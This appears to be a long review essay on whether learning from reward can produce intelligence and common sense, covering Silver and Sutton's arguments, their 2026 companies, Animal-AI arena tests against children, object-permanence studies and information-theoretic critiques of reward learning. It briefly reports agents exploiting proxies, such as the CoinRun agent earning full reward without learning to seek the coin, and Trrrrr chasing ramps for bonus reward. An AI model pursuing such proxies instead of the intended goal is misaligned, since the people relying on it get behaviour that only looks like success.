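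Glukhov also argues that some people don't maximise reward. He says typical innovators can expect to gain little or nothing, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, and a typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime from honest work. Silver and colleagues could answer that innovators get satisfaction as well as money, or that a learner with limited experience often misses the best option, like the people in learning traps who never discover that blue circles are fine. Both answers are plausible, but a theorist who can add a hidden reward or an excuse whenever the facts don't fit can never be proved wrong, so I doubt that examples from human life can settle much.

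### What AlphaZero didn't have to learn

Artificial agents make better evidence because researchers know their reward in advance. Developers of earlier Go programs had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate methods, and had great trouble fitting the parts together. AlphaZero had a single goal, winning, and learned all of these skills as parts of one way of playing, discovering new opening sequences as it did. When DeepMind applied the same method to chess, the program learned about king safety and the mobility of pieces. The method could have failed to produce these skills, so at least one result supports Silver and colleagues' argument.

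Roitblat's stronger objection is that DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, the board position as its input, a set of possible moves as its output, and a method for searching through sequences of moves. It never had to learn that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor. Roitblat saw no evidence that it could learn Monopoly. He suspects that experimenters often happen to choose setups that make learning easier, without noticing. Skinner's animals learned quickly partly because rats touch levers and pigeons peck at lit keys even without training.

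DeepMind's later program MuZero planned with a model it had learned from play, instead of using the rules as AlphaZero had. It mastered Atari video games as well as Go, chess and shogi. But it still used AlphaZero's search method, and it learned each game separately.

Roitblat concludes that rewards select among the available actions and cannot create new ones. This is certainly true of a mouse thrown into a cave, which has no wings and won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. It seems less true of an agent that can combine its basic actions freely. Selection can build new behavior from small enough actions, provided the agent already has them. AlphaZero started with the legal moves of Go and built its own openings from them, and the pigeon that learned to bowl began by only looking at the ball.

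Glukhov's example of a missing piece is lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, which he says a self-driving car will not invent through trial and error. He makes the same point about ideas. An agent could learn how many times to repeat a message over a noisy line, since it only has to tune one number to balance fewer errors against longer transmission. But Glukhov doesn't believe that it could come up with block codes, which protect a large block of data by adding a short summary, such as a checksum. He classes these as inventions, which he says are human creations. I don't see how he can defend that claim. AlphaZero's new openings didn't come from any human player, and the only reason to deny that they are inventions seems to be that a program made them.

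### Which environment is rich enough?

Playing Go didn't give AlphaZero common sense, so the argument depends heavily on which environments count as rich. Silver and colleagues mostly set this question aside. They think some form of intelligence will emerge whatever the details of the environment, just as a human brain acquires sophisticated abilities in any culture, although the details shape which abilities an agent gets. The brain is an odd example, since they also say that evolution may explain how a baby's brain is configured before it learns anything. Which abilities the agent gets also matters a great deal for common sense, because an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could learn to understand waves very well and still be very bad at dealing with toddlers.

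This argument could also be circular. If "rich" means that an agent needs many abilities to do well, the first step is true by definition, but nobody can tell whether an environment is rich until an agent has learned those abilities in it.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, add that how much an agent can learn from an environment depends on what it can already do. It learns nothing more from a challenge it has already solved, and little from one far beyond its abilities, so an expert may have nothing left to learn from an environment that is rich for a beginner. This is a problem for any static simulator, whose range of settings stays the same throughout training. The paper counts even NetHack as static, because the game's dungeons change from one attempt to the next only in the ways its designers provided for.

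Jiang and colleagues propose two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent trains on the environments or data it currently has. In the outer loop, the system keeps looking for new environments or data at the edge of what the agent can do. They imagine a virtual assistant that searches the web, buys products and hails cabs. If it learned only from a fixed collection of conversations or a fixed simulator, it would soon fall behind as products, events and people's use of language changed.

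They also define generality without mentioning reward. For a given set of tasks, one agent is more general than another if it reaches a minimum standard on more of them and does at least as well on every task the other agent can already manage. This definition offers a way out of Roitblat's circle, because the tasks needn't be the ones that earned the agent reward in training.

The real world doesn't run out of challenges, so it might be the single complex environment that Silver and colleagues have in mind. But learning in it is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, which is the main reason researchers train most reinforcement learning agents in simulators.

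### What would count against the claim

If an agent learned nothing useful in a simulated kitchen, that alone would be weak evidence against the argument, because a defender could blame the kitchen, the algorithm or the amount of training. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance the environment, the reward, the amount of experience and the abilities they expect.

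If an agent earned nearly the maximum reward in an environment thought to require an ability, but failed a transfer test (a set of unfamiliar tasks that anyone who had grasped the principle could solve), then the environment didn't require the ability after all. The CoinRun agent is a small example, since it earned full reward in training without learning to look for the coin. Researchers could also train several agents in one world with different rewards, such as food, survival time and pebbles. If those agents shared few abilities, that would count against the claim that the choice of reward hardly matters. And if agents levelled off far below the maximum reward however much experience and computing power they got, that would cast serious doubt on the conjecture about trial and error.

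None of these results would refute the looser hypothesis that intelligence "can be understood" as serving reward, which I think is a reason to care more about the conjecture.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes a more practical case. They admit that agents like AlphaZero never progressed from simulation, where problems are closed and rewards are precise, to the open-ended problems of the real world. Language models trained on human text could handle a far wider range of tasks, so most of the field switched to them. Silver and Sutton think the switch sacrificed an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Human data can't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet, and they believe its most useful sources are running out. They forecast that experience, the data an agent generates by acting in its environment, will become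 the main source of improvement and "ultimately dwarf" human data in scale.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that in 2024 was the first to achieve a medal-winning score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by working with a program that checks proofs. But a proof checker is an unusually convenient environment. It responds quickly, costs little to run and reliably tells a valid proof from an invalid one, whereas everyday tasks such as cooking have no comparable checker.

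Silver and Sutton want an agent in messier places to learn from a long stream of experience. A chatbot typically deals with one short exchange and carries little or nothing over to the next, whereas their health assistant would follow a user's sleep, activity and diet for months and adapt its advice.

The dirty plates show why this could matter for common sense. With the numbers used earlier, throwing them away earned 8 points and washing them earned −20. If the robot's experience ends that evening, it learns to throw them away. If its experience continues into the next day, the family finds the cupboard empty and deducts 50 points. Throwing the plates away then totals 8 − 50 = −42, which is worse than the −20 for washing them. Nobody had to foresee the problem and write a rule about plates, because the penalty came from the family wanting dinner.

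Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions in its environment. The reward might be exam results for a language tutor, or the measured strength of a sample for an agent that designs materials. At present, an expert often scores a system's answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. An agent that learns from such scores can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. People can still supply grounded rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is more informative than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

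Any one measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so they suggest letting the user's request shape the reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output a reward. For the request "improve my fitness", the result might look something like this:

r = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each measurement counts. The agent learns to behave in ways that increase r, while the system learns to adjust the weights so that the user reports being more satisfied. If the agent has talked someone into walking 30,000 steps a day and they complain of exhaustion, the system should lower the weight on steps. A little human feedback can guide a lot of learning this way. Silver and Sutton hope that the same process would correct a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as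 possible, once people show concern, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

This partly answers Glukhov, who thought that a person must anticipate every constraint. With this approach, people only have to notice a problem and object to it. But it does little about harms that nobody notices, or that nobody can undo. It also moves some of the common sense out of the agent and into the reward. The network that produces r has to learn, most obviously from human data, that a person who wants to get fit doesn't want to starve.

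The case against human data is weaker for common sense than for science. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They argue that only interaction with the world could take the agent beyond such ideas. But people 5,000 years ago knew that pots break and that guests expect to be fed. Common sense is by definition something nearly all adults already have, so an agent doesn't need to go beyond human knowledge to get it. A better argument for learning from experience is that people seldom write common sense down.

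### How the forecast stands in late 2026

The forecast has partly come true. Reward training is now a standard stage in building language models, but developers still begin with human text. The models have improved enormously since 2025, but their progress alone doesn't show which kind of data was responsible. Counting examples wouldn't show this either, because a hundred million proofs may teach a system less about everyday life than a much smaller collection of novels and letters to landlords.

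Progress on learning from long streams of experience has been slower. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) calls Sutton's plan for an agent that keeps learning in real time "contrarian" and contrasts it with data centres full of models whose parameters stay fixed while people use them. Sutton doesn't seem to think the field is close to building such an agent. In July 2026, he described current deep-learning methods as "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

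### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both authors have started companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. It was formed in November 2025, and Silver became a director on 16 January 2026, according to company records cited by Fortune (2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major funding). Muvija M reported for Reuters that the American venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round. Nvidia, Google and the British government also took part.

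The company's mission is to create "a superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain that Silver means a system that is supposed to learn everything "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs" without any pretraining. That is more ambitious than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. It would also test the 2021 argument much more cleanly than any chatbot could, because if a superlearner showed common sense, nobody could attribute it to having read about it.

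So far, the news from Ineffable has been about resources. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company would use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that it had hired six senior people. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, including three on AlphaStar, a program that in 2019 could beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. Ineffable confirmed the hires but declined to say more. None of these announcements came with a research result, so investors are relying on an argument and on Silver's record, which is largely in games and mathematics.

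Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's startup. They want to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they explain the need for continual learning with what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that everything an agent learns is an approximation it has to keep updating. They regard training on synthetic data as "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Existing networks also tend to lose old knowledge as they learn, which Sutton believes can be fixed.

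The big world hypothesis fits poorly with the best evidence for learning from reward, nearly all of which comes from small worlds with exact rules. If no simulator is rich enough, an agent has to learn common sense from the real world, in real time. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself in days, but a kitchen robot can practise washing up only as often as the family eats dinner.

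## Tests of physical common sense in agents trained by reward

An agent in a simulated world can practise as fast as the computer runs, but it is harder to find out what the agent has learned. If it reliably reaches the food in a virtual room, it may understand something about walls and boxes, or it may have learned only a few tricks that work in that room. Psychologists have the same problem with crows and apes, and have spent about a century designing experiments to tell understanding from such tricks.

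Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, proposed giving those experiments to reward-trained agents. They set language aside because they think a more basic kind of common sense comes first. To understand "The falling rock smashed the bottle", you have to know what a rock is, and therefore what an object is. You also have to understand motion, space, and how the fall caused the smash. Many animals grasp some of this without language.

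Reward learning makes the experiments possible because an agent trained this way in a 3D world can move around and has a reason to act. Researchers can't put a text-only assistant in a maze, and most robots at the time would have frozen or broken something in an unfamiliar situation. Shanahan and colleagues think researchers can present any cognitive challenge to an agent in a 3D world as a way of getting one kind of reward, such as touching a green ball.

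They claim less than Silver and colleagues do. They think an agent could acquire basic common sense from a rich virtual world if it had the right architecture, tasks and curriculum (a planned sequence of training tasks). But they doubt that any architecture of 2020 could learn a concept as abstract as "container". They also warn that agents can do complicated things in 3D worlds by exploiting correlations between pixels, without perceiving objects at all. For example, an agent can collect a lot of green balls by moving so that the green patch on its screen gets bigger, without knowing that a ball has a back or could roll behind something.

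### Passing on the first trial

One of their models is the trap-tube, which Seed and colleagues gave to rooks in 2006. The bird uses a stick to move a piece of food inside a clear tube. Moving the stick one way brings the food out, but moving it the other way drops the food into a trap, where the bird can't reach it.

With enough practice, a bird could learn which way to go by remembering what the tube looked like when it got the food. To test for this, the researchers gave the trained birds new tubes with the same working parts in different arrangements. Remembering the old tubes should not help with these, but a bird that understood that food falls where nothing holds it up should succeed almost immediately. Some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials.

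Tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, need similar care. In the simplest version, the experimenter hides food behind a screen while the animal watches, and the animal passes if it looks there. But it could pass by learning to search wherever it last saw food. In a harder version, the experimenter puts the food in one of three cups and then swaps that cup with an empty one. The food moves while hidden, so an animal that searches where it last saw the food will fail.

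Shanahan and colleagues want agents to meet the same standard. The test tasks should differ from the training tasks as much as possible, and an agent that relies on surface cues should fail them. The agent has to succeed on the first trial or within a few. They wouldn't be impressed by an agent that learned to find food in one style of cup and then managed another. They would rather train it on a quite different task involving hidden objects, then give it the standard test with no practice.

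Skilled behaviour is easy to over-interpret. A squirrel can be expert at cracking nuts without understanding that a shell is a container. Keas, which are New Zealand parrots, get food out of objects they have never seen before, but they might just be poking at cracks and seams. A real grasp of containers would include seeing that solid surfaces block each other, which makes a closed box both good for carrying things and awkward to open. Shanahan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to measure precisely how far a test is from the training, so whether a test is "unlike the training tasks" remains partly a matter of judgement.

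### The Animal-AI arena

All four had already helped to build a place to run such tests. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fenced virtual arena containing a ball-shaped agent. The agent sees through one camera and senses its own speed. It can move forwards and backwards, turn, climb ramps and push boxes, but it can't jump or grip.

Green and gold spheres give reward, and bigger ones give more. A green sphere also ends the episode. Red spheres and red "death zones" on the floor punish the agent and end the episode. Orange "hot zones" reduce the reward for as long as the agent stays on them. Every step also subtracts 1/T from the score, where T is the number of steps allowed. If the limit is 250 steps and the agent reaches a green sphere worth 2 points after 100 steps, it scores 2 − 100/250 = 1.6. If it had entered a death zone at that point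 instead, it would have scored −1 − 0.4 = −1.4.

The full testbed has 300 tasks in three variants each, or 900 in total. The tasks fall into ten levels, from fetching visible food to using blocks as tools. Researchers adapted nearly all of them from animal experiments.

Beyret and colleagues kept the tests secret for a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, so that nobody could train on them. Entrants could practise in the arena and arrange its objects however they liked. According to GoodAI, entrants knew only the names and brief descriptions of the ten test categories, and the only feedback they received was a score for each.

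### The 2019 competition and the children

The competition drew more than 60 entries, most of them trained by reward, with some hand-coded additions. The winner, Trrrrr, trained for 70 million steps, and the runner-up, ironbar, for 20 million. Both used modified versions of PPO, a method that developers have also used on language models. Trrrrr's designer gave it extra reward for moving vertically, which made it seek out ramps.

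*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of these agents with children aged 6 to 10 on four tasks from each level. Fifty-nine children finished all 40 tasks. The main analysis excluded any child or agent that did badly on the simplest level, which left 52 children. On average, the children earned 61% of the possible points and the agents earned 34%. At least six children solved each task.

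The third column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half, so 50% means the groups were evenly matched. The last two columns show where the two best agents ranked among the children, as percentiles. An agent at the 97th percentile did about as well as the very best children.

| Level | What it tests | Agent beats child | ironbar's percentile | Trrrrr's percentile |
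|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetching food in the open | 35% | 97 | 46 |
| 2 | Choosing the better reward | 43% | 38 | 72 |
| 3 | Getting round or over obstacles | 3% | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | Avoiding dangerous zones | 17% | 79 | 75 |
| 5 | Working out where food must be | 13% | 33 | 48 |
| 6 | Earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | 10% | 1 | 18 |
| 7 | Earlier tasks with the lights going out | 19% | 62 | 74 |
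| 8 | Remembering hidden food | 5% | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | Judging which group has more food | 14% | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 25% | 32 | 21 |

As a group, the agents kept up with the children only on levels 1 and 2. On levels 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, no agent's average score reached the pass mark. The two best agents did well when the lights went out, possibly because they received their speed as numbers, while the children had to read it off a display under time pressure.

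The agents compare better with the children on Level 10 than they should, because the children did badly there too. Babies can pull a string to reach an object at about 42 weeks. Most of these much older children failed the virtual equivalent, perhaps because they couldn't see the whole hook at once and the game had no pulling action. So failing a virtual test doesn't prove that someone lacks the understanding it is meant to measure. The children also played at home, where a parent could have helped, and had twice as long for each task as the agents.

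### Were the agents using surface cues?

Some of the failures are hard to explain if the agents understood the tasks. The agents could fetch food across an open arena, but did much worse when the walls, floor and ceiling were a strange colour. In two other tasks, the agent had to get round a Y-shaped fence to reach the food. The agent Trrrrr succeeded when it started outside the Y and the food was inside, but failed when the researchers swapped the positions.

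When they could see food behind a transparent wall, both of the top agents also drove into the wall and kept pushing. A rule based on pixels, such as "go towards the green patch", would produce this behaviour. Such a rule works well unless a transparent obstacle blocks the way.

In two tasks, agents had to wait for a better reward to roll down a ramp. Ironbar solved the version with the lights on and failed the one where they went out. Trrrrr did the reverse. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither agent had a general ability to wait, and that each one's behavior happened to suit one layout. The full competition results are consistent with this. For the 30 tests of delayed gratification, Animal-AI Olympics lists a best score of 16, by Trrrrr, and an average of 34% for the top ten teams. In another task, food dropped into a hole, and Trrrrr circled on a ramp instead of looking for it,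 evidently because an extra reward for climbing had trained it to favor ramps even when they didn't help.

I find the surface-cue explanation convincing for these agents, but it leaves open whether reward can teach anything deeper. An agent that has always practised among grey walls has earned no reward for learning that wall colour is irrelevant, just as the CoinRun agent earned none for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. The entrants chose their own training arenas, and Voudouris and colleagues didn't know what those arenas contained. A more varied curriculum might have removed some of the failures, though it is less obvious that more colours would have taught an agent to look behind things.

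### Newer learners in the same arena

In a later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) tried Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns from reward and also learns a world model. It had already beaten other reward learners at Minecraft and Atari games. For comparison, they trained a standard, model-free PPO agent.

One of their experiments was a virtual version of Skinner's chamber, with a button that delivers food. When PPO started each attempt at a random spot, it never learned to press the button in two million steps. The researchers then tried something like Skinner's shaping, placing the agent directly in front of the button, where it was likely to hit it by accident, and moving the starting point further away in stages. PPO now solved a few layouts, though not significantly more than an agent acting at random. Dreamer-v3 learned to press the button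 either way, and did better with the staged training. The training sequence therefore mattered, as Shanahan and colleagues expected, but it helped Dreamer-v3 more reliably than PPO.

The researchers also trained both agents on the testbed itself for 25 million steps, using one variant of each of the 300 tasks, and then gave them all 900 tests. This should have been easier than the competition, since the agents had already seen a third of the tests. Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have finished only 25th out of 64. A hand-written program that follows simple rules without learning would have come 27th. The random agent would have come 60th, and PPO 61st.

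The study also compared each competitor's odds of passing a task (passes divided by failures) with the random agent's. The children's odds were 47 times as high, Trrrrr's and ironbar's were about 22 times as high, and Dreamer-v3's were between 6 and 7 times as high. PPO's odds were not significantly different from the random agent's.

The agents did badly on tasks they had practised, so they had little knowledge to transfer. Their results therefore don't show that reward learning produces shallow knowledge that doesn't transfer. The results count more directly against the third step of Silver and colleagues' argument, that a powerful learner will come close to the best possible behaviour, but they are weak evidence because 25 million steps is a modest amount of training. Trrrrr had nearly three times as many, and Voudouris and colleagues expect that more practice and a better curriculum would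 help.

### Looking for hidden food

A study of object permanence gets closer to separating understanding from tricks. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested PPO and Dreamer-v3 agents, a hand-written program and 30 children aged 4 to 7. They used three kinds of task:

- **Cups.** Food falls into one of three walled areas, and the player must choose which ramp to climb. There is no way back out.
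- **Holes.** Food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and the player must drop into the right one.
- **Rolling food.** Food rolls from the middle of the arena to one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions, the lights go out before the food has got far enough to show which side it will reach.

Each kind of task rules out a trick that works on another. An agent that returns to where it last saw the food can pass the cup and hole tasks, but this doesn't help if the lights went out while the food was still in the middle. An agent that heads behind the biggest wall can pass many of the rolling tasks, but this doesn't help with the cup tasks, which have three equal walls, or the hole tasks, which have none.

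The researchers also made control versions that have a similar layout but keep the food visible. If an agent fails those too, its problem may be steering or avoiding obstacles. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, first with visible food and then with hidden food.

| | Cups | Holes | Rolling food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| Hand-written program | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
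| PPO, practised on visible food | 6 / 0 | 37 / 0 | 12 / 2 |
| Dreamer-v3, practised on visible food | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Dreamer-v3, practised on both | 6 / 7 | 21 / 6 | 27 / 25 |
| Children | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |

The clearest result comes from the tasks with holes. The Dreamer-v3 agent that had practised on visible food matched the children at reaching food it could see, so it could clearly cross the platform and drop into a hole. When the food was out of sight, the agent passed 6% of the tasks and the children passed 69%. The hand-written program, whose designers deliberately gave it no memory of things it had seen, shows the same pattern.

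That program also passed 49% of the tasks with hidden rolling food, so passing about half of them evidently doesn't require object permanence. The Dreamer-v3 agent that had practised on both passed 25%, which is therefore not evidence that it had object permanence. The cup tasks are harder to interpret. Each child played only one cup task with visible food, so the children's lower score there may not mean much, and the trained agents did too badly in both versions for a useful comparison.

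More practice sometimes made the agents worse. One Dreamer-v3 agent passed 80% of the basic tasks after practicing them for two million steps. Another practiced for ten million steps on basic tasks and tasks with visible or hidden food, and passed only 10% of the basic ones. This may be what Shanahan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton believes can be fixed. Such forgetting is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an agent will acquire common sense through one long, varied life.

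The study doesn't show whether the agents had no representation of an object persisting out of sight, or had one but couldn't hold on to it long enough to act. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses this kind of ambiguity by building artificial agents whose abilities the designers know. Its "fraudsters" lack object permanence but act as though they have it, while its "Achilles heel" agents have it but fail tasks because some other ability is weak. A fraudster could easily have a higher overall pass rate than an agent that really has object permanence, so researchers need to look at which tasks an agent fails and what those tasks have in common.

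### Language models in the arena

All the trained agents so far had learned from reward in the arena, with no text. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) instead gave control of the ball to three language models that can also read images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models had no training in the arena, only a written explanation of the game and whatever they had learned before.

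Each model saw a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees or go forward 10 units. It could also write down its reasoning. It then saw another picture and wrote the next script, up to 30 scripts in total. Each model took the same 40 tasks as the children aged 6 to 10 and did each task three times, which gave 12 attempts per level.

The models passed some tasks on levels 1 and 2 and only occasionally passed any on levels 5, 6 and 8. They scored about as well as the ten best competition entries on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but only because both groups passed so few tasks. The children did clearly better overall. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models a worked example of a simple level and retested them on levels 1 to 3. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, reaching the lower end of the children's range on level 3. Gemini got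 worse on both levels, and Claude's results were mixed.

These scores probably understate what the models knew. A model got no pictures while carrying out a script, so it could turn all the way around and miss food beside it. The models often lined up almost correctly and then rolled just past the target, whereas the reward-trained agents and the children could correct their course at every step. A person who played by sending written instructions and seeing one photo after each would also play clumsily.

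The experiment is also two years old. Its models are long out of date, and the competition agents are from 2019, so the results describe those particular systems and don't show the limit of what AI can do.

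## How much experience reward needs and what must be known beforehand

The children in the Animal-AI arena outscored agents that had practised there for millions of steps. But the children also had years of experience with real walls, food and rolling objects. Critics of reward learning conclude from comparisons like this that rewards contain too little information to teach an agent much, and that an agent must already know a good deal before rewards can teach it anything.

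### How much a win-or-lose signal can teach

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and finds out only whether it succeeded, then each attempt gives it on average at most this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An agent that succeeds half the time gets the maximum of 1 bit per attempt. If it succeeds one time in ten, a success gives −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits but a failure gives only −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, for an average of about 0.47 bits. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the average drops to 0.08 bits.

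If the kitchen inspector only ever says "clean" or "not clean", the robot gets at most one bit from an evening's work, whether it made a hundred movements or a million. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities takes about 10 bits. At 0.47 bits an evening, that takes at least three weeks of evenings, and common sense involves a lot more than one such choice.

A language model in pretraining gets feedback at every word. If it gave the next word a probability of one in eight, seeing that word gives it 3 bits of information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token can give a model up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining, when it knows nothing about which tokens are likely, and about 3 bits for most of the rest. In reward training, a model may write 10,000 tokens of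 reasoning before it finds out whether its answer is right, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks may take a million tokens. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reward training cuts the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for rewards, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Many of the bits in text are also nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

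### LeCun's cake and Karpathy's straw

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made a similar argument in 2016 by comparing intelligence to a cake. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts that the bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The icing was learning from human labels, and "the cherry on the cake is reinforcement learning". He later changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", meaning that a system learns to predict one part of its data from the rest.

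The slides for LeCun (2022), *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, estimate how much information each kind of learning provides. Reward gives a few bits for some samples, human labels give 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting future video frames gives millions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, LeCun puts a typical label at slightly less than 10 bits, the information in a choice among a thousand categories.

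Yann LeCun advised researchers in 2022 to abandon reinforcement learning if they wanted to give machines common sense and reasoning, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning*. He thinks common sense is a collection of models of the world, which babies build largely by watching.

Researchers at DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, showed the picture in a 2017 talk and supported it with a method called hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from many of its failures by treating whatever it achieved as if that had been the goal. If a robot aims for the top shelf but puts the cup on the middle one, the attempt becomes a good example of how to reach the middle shelf. The method helps less when the robot smashes the cup, because that outcome is rarely a useful goal.

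LeCun's arithmetic also doesn't explain why prediction worked for text first, since by his count video contains far more information. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he was surprised that such simple prediction worked so well for text. He also says that learning from video is much harder. A system can't predict how every leaf on a tree will move, so it wastes effort on details it has no way of knowing. LeCun now works on systems that predict an abstract summary of what comes next. If millions of bits per sample weren't enough to produce understanding, counting bits is a poor way to rank methods, and a low count is weaker evidence against reward than it first appears.

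In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who worked on early agents at OpenAI, called reinforcement learning "terrible", though he added that everything before it was much worse. He imagines a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a single judgement of the final result is used to reward every step. A person who had solved the problem would review the solution to see which parts had gone well.

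These errors should average out over enough problems, but that takes a lot of attempts, which is the cost the critics are complaining about.

### Why a few bits can be enough for some systems

Reward training improves language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reports that strong gains can appear in as few as ten training steps. It suggests that this is because the feedback is focused on the task. Pretraining gives feedback on everything in the text, most of which is unrelated to the task, whereas a reward depends only on whether the task succeeded. The essay also reports that training a model to imitate its own successful answers word by word works less well than rewards, even though imitation provides more feedback.

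This is a good answer to the scarcity objection for a model that already knows a lot, because a few bits can be enough to select which of its abilities to use. But it makes the prospects look worse for an agent that starts from scratch. The essay accepts that rewards supply far too little information for such an agent to learn a language, and compares giving it a bigger network to enlarging a cave that a trickle of water has to fill.

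Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random clicking and typing hardly ever earned a reward, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train agents for similar tasks, but they start from a language model. So how much experience an agent needs depends heavily on what it knows beforehand.

### What people bring to a video game

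Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people. They built a game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes, falls and a pink monster. Players weren't told the goal. The researchers then redrew the game to hide different visual cues, but kept the same rules, layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

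| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
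| All these kinds of cue hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what keys are for saved people time. Nearly everyone who played the original version went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks did so. More general expectations mattered more. People slowed down most when they could no longer assume that anything standing out from the background was worth visiting, or that things that look alike behave alike.

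In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random. So many of them gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may be too low, because people who were struggling had the most reason to quit.

The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see, so the researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes, giving it extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict. The agent needed about four million actions to solve the unaltered version. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they could be used for made no significant difference to it, so people were probably slowed down by the loss of familiar cues. But the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Its type of network treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen,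 so even this agent had some useful assumptions built in.

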